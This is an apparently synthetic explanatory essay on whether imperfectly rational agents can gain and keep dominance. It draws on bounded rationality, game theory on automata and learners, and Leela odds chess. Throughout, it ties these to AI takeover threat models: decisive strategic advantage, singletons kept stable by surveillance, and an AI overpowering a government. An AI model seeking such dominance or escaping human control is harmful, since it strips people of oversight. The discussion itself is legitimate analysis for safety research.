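# Whether imperfectly rational agents can become dominant and secure their goals

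## What imperfect rationality, dominance and secure goals mean

People, firms, states, animals and computer programs all compete for power while reasoning imperfectly. They misjudge odds, contradict themselves, forget things and run out of time. Game theorists, economists and decision theorists have long studied the losses these faults cause. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now study them too, because they want to know what a powerful but fallible machine could do. One question is whether an imperfectly rational agent can become dominant, which means gaining enough power over others that they cannot stop it from getting its way. The other is whether it can then secure its goals, which means achieving what it wants and protecting that outcome from rivals, accidents and changes in the agent itself.

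Humans are the best-known case of imperfectly rational agents becoming dominant. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, calls them "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior", yet they control the fate of every other large animal. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then, the wild total has fallen by more than half, while the combined total for humans and domesticated mammals has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes. The early figures rest on thin data, but an error large enough to reverse the trend is hard to imagine. The decline began when people still used stone tools and presumably misunderstood most of nature. Our World in Data estimates that wild land mammals weighed about 120 million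 tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million by 10,000 years ago, though researchers dispute how much of that loss hunters caused.

Ripple and colleagues (2019), in *Are we eating the world's megafauna to extinction?*, examined the 362 living species of megafauna, the largest vertebrates. Among those with enough data, 70% are declining and 59% are threatened with extinction. Direct killing for meat or body parts endangers 159 of the 162 threatened species with threat data, and none of these animals can make people stop. The Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point in his book *Superintelligence* that what happens to many species now depends more on humans than on the species themselves.

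This is an existence proof, meaning that one instance is enough to show that something can happen. It proves that an agent can dominate far less capable opponents without being perfectly rational, partly because they cannot exploit its mistakes. A wolf gains nothing from a farmer's muddled preferences, but a rival farmer might.

Humans became dominant collectively, so their dominance does not prove that a single human could do the same. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes little of this to his own intellect. He relies on knowledge that earlier people stored up and on the banks and networks through which living people coordinate. Bostrom also attributes human technology to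 information that accumulates over generations.

That stock of knowledge grew even though the people who passed it on learned imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports that Boyd and Richerson attribute much of this growth to imitation. They argue that most people copy, a few improve on what they copy, and the culture adapts faster than genes could. But people who copy readily also copy harmful customs.

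The human case also doesn't settle contests among near-equals, who all draw on the same inheritance. Greater intelligence seems to help rather little in those contests. AI Impacts gives a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far short of dominance. But an artificial agent's position relative to humanity may differ from that of a single human. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored information and at coordinating, but adds that their power would still depend on the rights and positions people gave them.

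### Perfect rationality and four ways to miss it

To call an agent imperfect, one needs a standard. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, state the classical one: a perfectly rational agent acts at every instant so as to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility u of each possible outcome x by its probability p and adds up the results:

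EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

For someone who cares only about money, and equally about every euro, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth nothing.

An agent can meet this ideal whatever its goal, even if it only wants to count blades of grass. It can also be ignorant about the world, since the probabilities it uses are its own. But it must know everything that follows logically from what it knows, however much reasoning that would take. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience.

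Real agents depart from ideal rationality in four ways. One is choosing a worse action than the best one they know, as when a chess player sees the winning move but hastily plays another. This is a failure of execution only, since the player's knowledge and goals are sound.

Imperfectly rational agents can also hold beliefs that fit their evidence badly. An agent that reasons well from misleading evidence may be wrong too, but that is bad luck rather than irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who overestimate how often airliners crash because they have seen television pictures of crashed aircraft. Someone with beliefs like these may plan flawlessly and still fail.

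Preferences can also be inconsistent. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no set of utilities fits, because tea would need a higher number than itself. Decision theorists call this a violation of transitivity. Incoherence is the broader term for choices or preferences that cannot all serve one consistent goal. Researchers disagree about how often people have such preferences. Cycles like this were long thought common, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this view has been reassessed, because many of the experiments did not separate preferences that conflict at one moment, which violate the ideal of rationality, from preferences that change over time, which need not. Loss aversion has held up better, though in a weaker form. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, so people value the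 same sum differently depending on the starting point they compare it with. A 2024 meta-analysis put the mean at 1.97 and the median at 1.69.

Finally, an agent can lack the memory or computing power to work out what its own knowledge implies. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) imagine a choice between 0.6 for certain and a payment equal to the binary digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. A perfectly rational agent calculates the digit and chooses accordingly. That calculation is probably beyond any physical agent, so a sensible one treats 0 and 1 as equally likely and takes the 0.6.

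The four overlap in practice, since an agent with too little time to think will end up with worse beliefs and hastier choices. They are still worth distinguishing, because a rival can bet against a false belief but not against a random error in carrying out an action.

### Doing well within limits

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term bounded rationality in the 1950s. He wanted to replace the all-calculating agent of economic theory with one that has only the information and computing capacity of an actual organism. In chess, one of his examples, a player using the textbook method would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon's alternative was satisficing, in which the agent sets a threshold, called its aspiration level, and takes the first option that meets it. For example, a driver might accept the first parking space within five minutes'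 walk.

Simon at first thought people settle for a good enough option because they "have not the wits to maximize". Later work found that departing from ideal rationality is not always a handicap. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1969 that even a method that violates transitivity may prove superior once one counts the time and effort deliberation takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on small data sets, crude formulas that give every factor equal weight commonly predict better than carefully fitted ones.

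Russell and Subramanian turned the thought into a definition. Fix a machine M, the set L of all programs it can run, and a set E of environments with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that results when M runs program l in those environments. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

or in words, the program with the highest average among all those the machine can run. Perfect rationality involves a maximum over every conceivable rule for turning observations into actions, whether or not any machine could follow the rule in time. Chess under tournament conditions brings out the difference. A program that searches every line to the end would find the right move, but long before then its flag would have fallen and it would have lost on time.

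An example from their paper shows how a faster procedure can be worth more than a more accurate one. One procedure takes 5 seconds and gives a decision worth 0.5. Another takes 7 seconds and gives a decision worth 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an agent with no decision ready gets nothing. The slower procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.21. The faster one finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.25.

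Russell and Subramanian hold that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. If they are right, any agent that becomes dominant will be imperfectly rational, so it is no longer interesting to ask only whether such an agent can become dominant. The remaining questions are how far an agent falls short of perfect rationality, in which of the four ways, and how its rivals compare.

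### From a lead to lasting control

The strongest form of dominance is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The power to destroy may also be far from enough, because domination can require safety from present and future attack.

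Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had earlier used the term "singleton" for the arrangement such a lead might produce, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage may never set up a singleton if it doesn't use that advantage. A singleton can also form with nobody in the lead, for instance if all advanced cultures converge on the same values. Humanity dominates the other animals but is not a singleton, because it has no single agency at the top.

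Gaining power, using it and securing goals with it are separate achievements. Whalers managed the first two but failed at the third. By the twentieth century they had fast ships and explosive harpoons, against which whales had no defence, and they used this power to take the oil and meat they wanted. But together the fleets killed whales faster than the herds could replace them, and the industry's catch collapsed. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that wild marine mammals today weigh about 70% less in total than in the 1850s, even after some recovery in recent decades. Each fleet may have acted sensibly, since a competitor might have caught any whale it spared, but the whalers as a group had no way to restrain their members.

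A singleton would have such a way, but nobody outside it could correct its errors or exploit them. A state with ruinous institutions ordinarily falls behind its competitors, loses people to them or learns from their example. Bostrom observes that these correctives would be missing under a bad singleton.

### Terms from game theory

In game theory, a payoff is the utility a player ends up with, and a strategy is a plan for what the player will do in every possible situation. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Whaling is a mixed-motive game because the fleets compete for each whale but all want the herds to survive.

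The standard mixed-motive example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so game theorists call defection a dominant strategy. This sense of "dominant" is unrelated to dominance over others. If both players follow their dominant strategy, each gets 1 point, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

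A player's security level, or maxmin, is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 1, since a defector never gets less. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. A player who always shows heads can lose every round. Tossing the coin takes no skill and guarantees an average of zero, which is the security level, even against the best opponent.

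Oesterheld and colleagues define a kind of limited agent that keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to act, and follows those whose predicted rewards it receives. They prove that if one of the agent's options always guarantees a certain payoff, the agent learns to obtain at least that much in the long run. In a contest, though, the agent may lose before it has learned to do this.

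In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, so one may cooperate now to keep the other cooperating later. This reason to cooperate disappears when players with unlimited powers of thought both know the number of rounds. Both defect in the last round because no round follows it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Limits on the players can restore cooperation, so two limited players can both do better than two perfect ones. In Neyman's theorem, which Russell and Subramanian cite, the players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and hence a fixed memory. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the game has an essentially cooperative equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone.

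### The answers in dispute

People who have considered whether imperfect agents can win and keep power mostly give one of three answers. Some hold that errors only hinder an agent, and that a capable enough one wins anyway. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued this using the example of humans, who sabotage themselves but still control the earth.

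Others see errors as a barrier, because pursuing power over long periods takes consistency that error-prone agents lack. Sohl-Dickstein argues that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, and concludes that superhuman AI is unlikely to be superhumanly effective at pursuing a goal its makers did not intend.

A third answer is that an imperfect agent may gain power but can't keep control for good, because rivals, accidents or its own changing aims will eventually undo what it built. But Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop challenges from within.

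## How much better a reasoner must be to win a direct contest

In some zero-sum games, a player can hold out indefinitely against an opponent with vastly more memory. This is despite the fact that mistakes should do the most harm in zero-sum games, where the opponent has no reason to spare the player. Game theorists have worked out roughly how much more memory the opponent needs before the player can no longer hold out.

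### Memory as a number of states

The usual model of a limited player is the finite automaton. Each of the machine's states specifies an action and a rule for choosing the next state based on the opponent's move. For example, a machine that plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. After each round, it moves to the state that matches the opponent's move. A player may choose its machine at random but cannot change it once the game has begun.

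The number of states measures memory because the current state is all the machine keeps of the past. If two histories lead to the same state, the machine behaves identically after both. Neyman makes this exact in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1997): the smallest machine that can carry out a strategy has as many states as the strategy has different continuations. A machine that had to distinguish every possible record of the last 20 coin tosses would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, one for each record. Repeating a fixed pattern of 20 heads and tails takes far fewer states, at most one for each of the 20 places in the pattern.

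### Hiding in a long pattern

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied infinitely repeated zero-sum games between two machines of unequal size. He proved that if the larger machine's size is only a polynomial function of the smaller one's, such as its square or tenth power, the advantage from its extra memory shrinks to zero as both machines grow. The average payoff per round approaches the value of a single round, which is the average each side can secure against the other's best play. In matching pennies, that value is zero.

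In Neyman's version of the theorem, the smaller machine has n states and the larger has m(n). The smaller one can secure the value in the limit whenever

log m(n) / n → 0 as n → ∞

If m(n) is n¹⁰, the numerator is 10 log n, which grows much more slowly than n, so the fraction shrinks toward zero. If m(n) is 2ⁿ, the fraction doesn't shrink. The larger machine therefore has to be exponentially larger to benefit from its size.

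The weaker player protects itself by ignoring its opponent. Before a game of matching pennies, it tosses a coin n times, and its machine then repeats the resulting pattern forever. An opponent that learned the pattern could win every round. But each time the pattern restarts, the opponent's machine is in one of its m states, and that state determines how it plays against the pattern until the next repetition. From any one state, the chance of predicting much more than half of the n tosses is small and shrinks exponentially as n grows. Having m possible starting states multiplies this chance by at most m, which helps little unless m is exponentially large in n.

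Suppose the weaker player has 1,000 states and the stronger one has a million. To win 60% of the rounds from a given state, the stronger player must call at least 600 out of 1,000 tosses correctly. Azuma's inequality, a bound on runs of luck that Neyman uses in the proof, limits the chance of this to e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The chance of this happening for even one of the million states is then at most 0.2%. So the weaker player can be 99.8% sure of losing less than 60% of the rounds in the long run.

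This player tosses its coin only before the game. If it can keep tossing during play, it needs almost no memory, since a single state is enough to toss the coin, show the result and start again. Neyman calls the theory of zero-sum games trivial for machines that can randomise in this way.

### What exponentially more memory buys

A machine that is large enough can win by trial and error. In Neyman's construction, it guesses the smaller machine's next n actions at random and plays the winning reply to each. If an action doesn't match the guess, the larger machine guesses again. Once a guess has held for n rounds, the smaller machine has taken more steps than it has states, so it must have returned to an earlier state. If the larger machine has also guessed where this loop starts, it can repeat its replies and win every round from then on. With two possible actions per round, a guess of n actions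 is right about once in 2ⁿ tries, so the larger machine needs enough states for roughly that many guesses.

The smaller player then gets only its maxmin in pure actions, the highest payoff it can guarantee without randomising. It would do no worse if the opponent saw each of its moves before replying. In matching pennies, it loses every round.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the threshold beyond which this happens in every zero-sum game. If the smaller machine has k states, and the two players have |I| and |J| actions to choose from, the larger machine needs about

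min(|I|, |J|)ᵏ

states. Each player in matching pennies has two actions, so against a 20-state opponent the threshold is of the order of 2²⁰, or about a million states. But the theorem is asymptotic, which means that it describes what happens as k grows without limit. For a machine with only 20 states, the figure of a million just illustrates the scale. Neyman's guessing machine would need at least several hundred times as many.

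The larger machine's winnings don't drop suddenly just below the threshold either. Neyman and Spencer show that for large k, an opponent with 2.001ᵏ states wins practically every round of matching pennies, while one with 1.999ᵏ still wins nearly all of them. They leave open how much a machine can win when it is well below the threshold but still exponentially larger than its opponent.

The stronger side also needs time. Neyman's guarantee for his guessing machine requires at least n³ × 2ⁿ rounds, which is more than eight billion for 20 states. An opponent with unlimited memory can need far fewer rounds. According to Neyman and Spencer, the number only has to grow faster than k log k, roughly the number of binary digits needed to describe a machine with k states. Neyman conjectured that in contests shorter than this, even unlimited memory gives no advantage.

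An exponential number of states may require little memory. Twenty bits can represent 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and a pocket calculator has more memory than that. An ordinary computer could record a pattern of a billion moves and wait for it to repeat. A repeating pattern therefore protects a weaker player only if it is too long for the opponent to record. Fresh coin tosses protect the player against any opponent, but only if the player knows which random mixture of moves to use. The right mixture is obvious in matching pennies but not in most real contests.

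### Opponents who learn from experience

A player that doesn't know the right mixture can try to learn it. Computer scientists judge such learners by their regret, which is what the best single action would have earned over the whole game minus what the learner earned. Suppose an opponent shows heads in 60 of 100 rounds of matching pennies, and the learner wins when the coins match. Showing heads every time would have earned the learner 60 − 40 = 20 dollars. If it earned only 5, its regret is 15. A no-regret algorithm is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its expected regret per round shrinks to zero. Some are very simple. Multiplicative Weights, for example, just raises the probability of actions that have paid well so far.

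Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a strategic player, whom they call the optimiser, can extract from a no-regret learner. In a zero-sum game, the optimiser can average no more than the game's value in the long run. In matching pennies, for example, if the optimiser favours heads, a learner who wins when the coins match will do about as well as if it had shown heads throughout. The optimiser can avoid losing on average only by showing each side half the time, which leaves both players with an average of zero. A crude learner in a zero-sum game therefore ends up as safe as a player who knew the right mixture from the start, though it may lose a good deal while learning.

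In mixed-motive games the learner is less safe. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could get in a single round if it announced its mixture of actions in advance and the learner then chose its best reply. This is often more than the optimiser gets at an equilibrium where both choose simultaneously. Deng and colleagues prove that, against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can bring its average payoff per round as close as it likes to this value, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. It keeps playing nearly the mixture it would have announced, and the learner finds the best reply from experience, so no announcement is needed.

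The optimiser can sometimes get even more than that. In the following game, adapted from their paper, the optimiser chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it announces Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle and the optimiser loses 2. If it announces Bottom exactly half the time, Right is as good as Middle for the learner, and the optimiser averages 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

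Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds against each other. Like Multiplicative Weights, this learner nearly always picks the action with the best total so far. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds. Over those rounds, Left would have earned the learner 5, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner settles on Left. The optimiser then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. Within six rounds, the total for Left falls below zero and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but Middle needs the whole second half to make up its earlier losses, so the learner stays with Right almost to the end. The optimiser earns 2 in nearly every round of the second half, which averages to about 1 per round over the whole game.

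The learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned it noticeably more than zero over all 1,000 rounds. But it played Right in more than 490 rounds where Middle would have earned it 1 per round. Swap regret is a stricter measure that includes this loss. For each action, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by playing another action in the rounds where it chose that one.

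Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't get more than the Stackelberg value, on average, from a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Over all the rounds in which such a learner plays Right, the optimiser has used some mixture of Top and Bottom. Right must be very nearly the best reply to that mixture, or the learner would have swap regret. So the optimiser earns no more in those rounds than if it had announced the mixture beforehand, and the Stackelberg value is by definition what the best announcement earns. The same holds for Left and Middle. This protection doesn't take great intelligence, since there is a standard way of converting any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. A no-regret learner with only two actions has no swap regret even without the conversion.

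*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that this condition can't be relaxed, because for any learner that doesn't meet it, there is a game in which an optimiser can gain more than the Stackelberg value round after round. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that against a learner that does meet it, the optimiser can do no better in the long run than play its Stackelberg mixture every round.

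The optimiser still has an advantage in many games. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), when two players both use no-swap-regret algorithms, either can secure its Stackelberg value by abandoning its own algorithm while the other keeps learning. An optimiser can lose this advantage when it faces several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) constructs a game in which an optimiser facing two learners gets less than the Stackelberg value. Gilboa and Samet found that a less sophisticated player may even do better than a more sophisticated opponent in a mixed-motive game.

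The guarantee also concerns the long run, which may be very long. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the optimiser's extra profit fades very slowly. It also notes that learners need stronger safeguards in games with private information or several moves, a result it credits to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025). Most real struggles for power involve both private information and several moves.

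### How much material skill is worth in chess

In matching pennies, the weaker player can quickly find a safe strategy. A chess player who starts with an extra queen almost certainly has a winning strategy, but has to find it move by move. Researchers can therefore use chess to measure how large a head start a better reasoner can overcome when the safe strategy is hard to find.

Chess players measure skill in Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

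E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, counting a draw as half a win. With a 400-point advantage, the expected score is 91%. Grandmasters must have reached a rating of 2500 at some point, and the world's top players are above 2700.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program far stronger than any human. Its developers have built versions that give odds, meaning they start the game with a piece missing. The table gives humans' results in some contests against these versions. "Blitz" here means about three minutes per player for the whole game, plus two seconds per move.

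| Human side | Rating or rank | Leela's missing piece | Time for the human | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | about 2690 | knight | mostly blitz | 6, 2, 2 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 2687 | knight | mostly blitz | 1, 7, 6 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 2473 | knight | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 2, 5, 1 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | world number two | knight | blitz | 0, 1, 8 |
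| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | elite grandmaster | rook | blitz | 2, 5, 7 |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | average 2714 | rook | mostly blitz | 9, 11, 39 |
| Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | average 2166 | rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 5, 8, 18 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores for Navara and Liang, and Liang's rating comes from the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Blass and Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, discuss Benjamin's and Caruana's results in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman also reported Nakamura's score in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The figures for the top 50 and Jerusalem come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Most of the evidence therefore comes from people involved in the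 project, though the games took place on Lichess, where anyone can look them up.

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating and received the same odds, but Navara won easily and Liang lost. Between the two matches, the developers had replaced Leela's general-purpose neural network with one they had trained for odds games. Even a program already superhuman at ordinary chess needed special preparation before it could beat a strong grandmaster when starting a knight down.

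Thinking time mattered at least as much. Benjamin, a former US champion well past his peak, won his match with an hour on the clock, and the day after it ended Caruana lost almost every game at blitz. Leela took only a second or so per move in Benjamin's match, so its own thinking time doesn't explain the gap. Leela Chess Zero estimates the effect from the rook-odds games. Against the top-50 grandmasters at blitz, Leela performed like a player rated 2909, but in the slow games in Jerusalem it performed like one rated 2321. Part of this roughly 600-point difference may be spurious, because many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who had probably outgrown their official ratings. Kaufman puts the break-even point in slow games at a rating of about 2400 for a missing rook and 2600 for a missing knight.

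When Leela plays without its queen, its results depend even more on the time limit. In games where each player had one minute in total, it won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against players rated above 3000 on Lichess. Lichess ratings for such fast games run far higher than official ones. But Kaufman adds that with one extra second per move, the best humans come out ahead.

In a 2026 prize challenge, Leela started each game without its queen and its human opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per side plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, had a winning score, 20 to 14. The next best player lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close to an even score. Players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on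 average.

Those long games suggest that Leela wins by keeping the position complicated, so that its opponent has to find one good move after another, and by recovering a little material each time the opponent makes a small error. Leela Chess Zero checked the Jerusalem games with another chess program and found that every human who beat Leela had played with at least 97% accuracy, while some of those who lost had reached 90 to 92%. A player with an extra rook can therefore play well by human standards and still lose.

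The results may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its games on Lichess, suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder challenge once they start winning regularly, while people who keep losing carry on. Opponents may also play too fast because Leela does. This objection applies less to the prize games, because the players had a reason to take their time and try their best.

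Leela loses much of its advantage in simpler positions. A near-beginner who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life described, in a comment on that analysis, how he beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. It took him nine games. He exchanged pieces until Leela had so few moves left that he could check each one for danger. Someone with more resources but less skill may be able to do the same outside chess, for example by refusing complicated deals with a cleverer rival.

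Chess also gives the better reasoner advantages it may not have elsewhere. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the program can practise as often as its developers like. Leela's developers trained it against a model of how humans play, and by December 2025 its odds versions had played a million games on Lichess. An agent that wanted to overpower a government could hardly practise like that, and it might not survive a failed first attempt. Material shortages can also do more harm in war than in chess. Leela can still move its other pieces when it lacks a rook, but an army without fuel may be unable to move at all, and under Lanchester's law a shortage of soldiers gets worse as the battle goes on. Finally, a program that is stronger than every human in normal play can still have serious weaknesses. Superhuman Go programs have lost to bizarre tactics that a human would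 have seen through.

In a chess game between a human and the engine Leela, neither player can bargain or act outside the game. A human who is a queen ahead cannot demand terms, bring in an ally or switch off the computer, and Leela cannot threaten to do damage elsewhere. In contests where the parties can do such things, the one that calculates better may still have to give way.

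## Threats and commitments made by limited or error-prone agents

Being unable to change one's mind can be an advantage in a mixed-motive game. Suppose a player threatens to do something that would hurt both sides. The threat fails if the opponent expects the player to reconsider when the time comes, but if the opponent knows that the player can't reconsider, giving in may be the best reply. A player with very little memory or judgement can therefore sometimes get more out of a relationship than an opponent with unlimited memory and judgement.

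### Blackmail by a simple machine

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied repeated games between a player restricted to finite automata and an opponent with no limits. The automata were connected, meaning that the opponent can move the machine from any state to any other through some series of moves, so nothing the opponent does has permanent consequences. Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy against such machines, a single plan that does best against any of them. Roughly, the unlimited player experiments until it has worked out how the machine behaves, then steers it into the most profitable loop of states and keeps it there. The experiments don't lower its long-run payoff, because the game never ends and only the average payoff counts.

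The limited player knows that its opponent will end up playing the best reply to any machine. It can sometimes exploit this by choosing a machine to which the best reply benefits the limited player. Gilboa and Samet call this strategy blackmail.

A machine with four states can blackmail an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. As long as the opponent always cooperates, the machine alternates between cooperating and defecting. The opponent gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5, while the machine averages 4. If the opponent defects when the machine cooperates, the machine defects until the opponent has cooperated three times. The opponent then gets 5, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 1.25. If the opponent defects forever, so does the machine, and both get 1. The opponent's best reply is therefore to accept 1.5, half of what it would get if both always cooperated, and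 being more intelligent would not help it do better.

The blackmailing machine has to leave its opponent more than 1, because the opponent can get 1 by always defecting. With these payoffs, that keeps the machine's own average below 13/3, or about 4.33. Someone also has to choose the right machine, since a limited player whose machine always cooperates will get 0 in every round.

Blackmail works here because both sides prefer some other outcome to mutual defection. In a zero-sum game, whatever hurts the opponent helps the machine, so the machine has no concession to offer and can't threaten an outcome that is bad for both. Gilboa and Samet show that in such games the unlimited player can push the machine's average payoff down to its security level, even if the machine isn't connected.

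### Machines that never forgive

In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang dropped the condition that the machine must be connected. This allows strategies they call vengeful, which may punish the opponent forever for one early move. One machine might defect forever if the opponent opens by defecting, while another might defect forever if the opponent opens by cooperating. An opponent that doesn't know which machine it faces has no safe opening, so no single strategy is best against both.

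Fortnow and Whang prove that the unlimited player still has a strategy that meets a weaker standard. After a grace period, it does as well as any other strategy that made the same moves during that period. But the player may have made its fatal mistake by then, and the best it can do afterward is accept the punishment.

Learning how a machine works can also take an extremely long time. One machine defects until the opponent has played a particular sequence of moves, which works like a password. If the machine has n states, the password can be n − 1 moves long. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, there is some password it will need more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ moves to find. That is about half a million rounds for 20 states, and more than 17,000 years for 40 states at one round per second.

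Matching pennies is much easier for the stronger player than games in which an automaton can withhold rewards until its opponent plays a password. Fortnow and Whang give a method that learns to beat any finite automaton at matching pennies in a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's number of states. The automaton can't withhold rewards, because the stronger player can win any round by predicting which side of the coin it will show. Whenever the stronger player loses a round, it can correct the prediction it got wrong.

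The contrast is even greater when the weaker player can run any program that works in polynomial time, a standard measure of what computers can do in practice. In matching pennies, an opponent can go down a list of all such programs and drop each one as soon as it predicts a move wrongly. The opponent eventually reaches the right program and never loses again. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fortnow and Whang construct a program that repeatedly checks whether some algorithm reproduces one of its opponent's earlier moves. Whenever one does, the program defects for about as long as the game has already lasted. Any opponent that follows an algorithm sets off these defections again and again. With the payoffs in their paper, such an opponent averages at most 2.5, while a strategy that no computer could carry out would average 4.

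The power to reward and punish can protect a limited player from an opponent that would easily beat it in a zero-sum game. But these theorems concern endless games between players who can't leave. An opponent that can leave or disable the limited player doesn't need to find the best reply.

### Visible irrationality and reputation

Gilboa and Samet's machine can't back down because of how it works, but people usually can, so their threats are harder to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person who seems irrational has an advantage in making threats believable. One of his examples is a stranger at the door who demands ten dollars and threatens to stab himself if he doesn't get it. A wild-eyed stranger is more likely to get the money than a calm one, who would presumably leave unharmed if refused. Schelling also pointed out that threats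 have little effect on people who can't understand them.

An agent's irrationality deters others only if they can see it before they decide. They must also expect the agent to hold back if they comply. If a stranger threatens to stab himself unless he is paid, but seems likely to do it even after he gets the money, there is no reason to pay.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that threats can fail when everyone is known to be rational. He imagined a chain store that operates in many markets, with a different competitor deciding in each market whether to enter. If one enters, the store can share the market or fight by cutting prices, which costs both of them money. The store's only reason to fight is to scare off later competitors. In the last market there are none left, so the store will share it. Fighting in the second-to-last market therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the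 store will share that market too. The same reasoning extends back to the first market, just as it rules out cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. Every competitor therefore enters and the store never fights, although one would expect it to fight the early entrants.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) found that a tiny doubt is enough to reverse this result. In their model, the entrants can't rule out that the store is "strong", meaning it benefits from fighting. It may have unusual costs, or its owner may enjoy being tough, which an outsider might call irrational. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight, because fighting makes it look strong.

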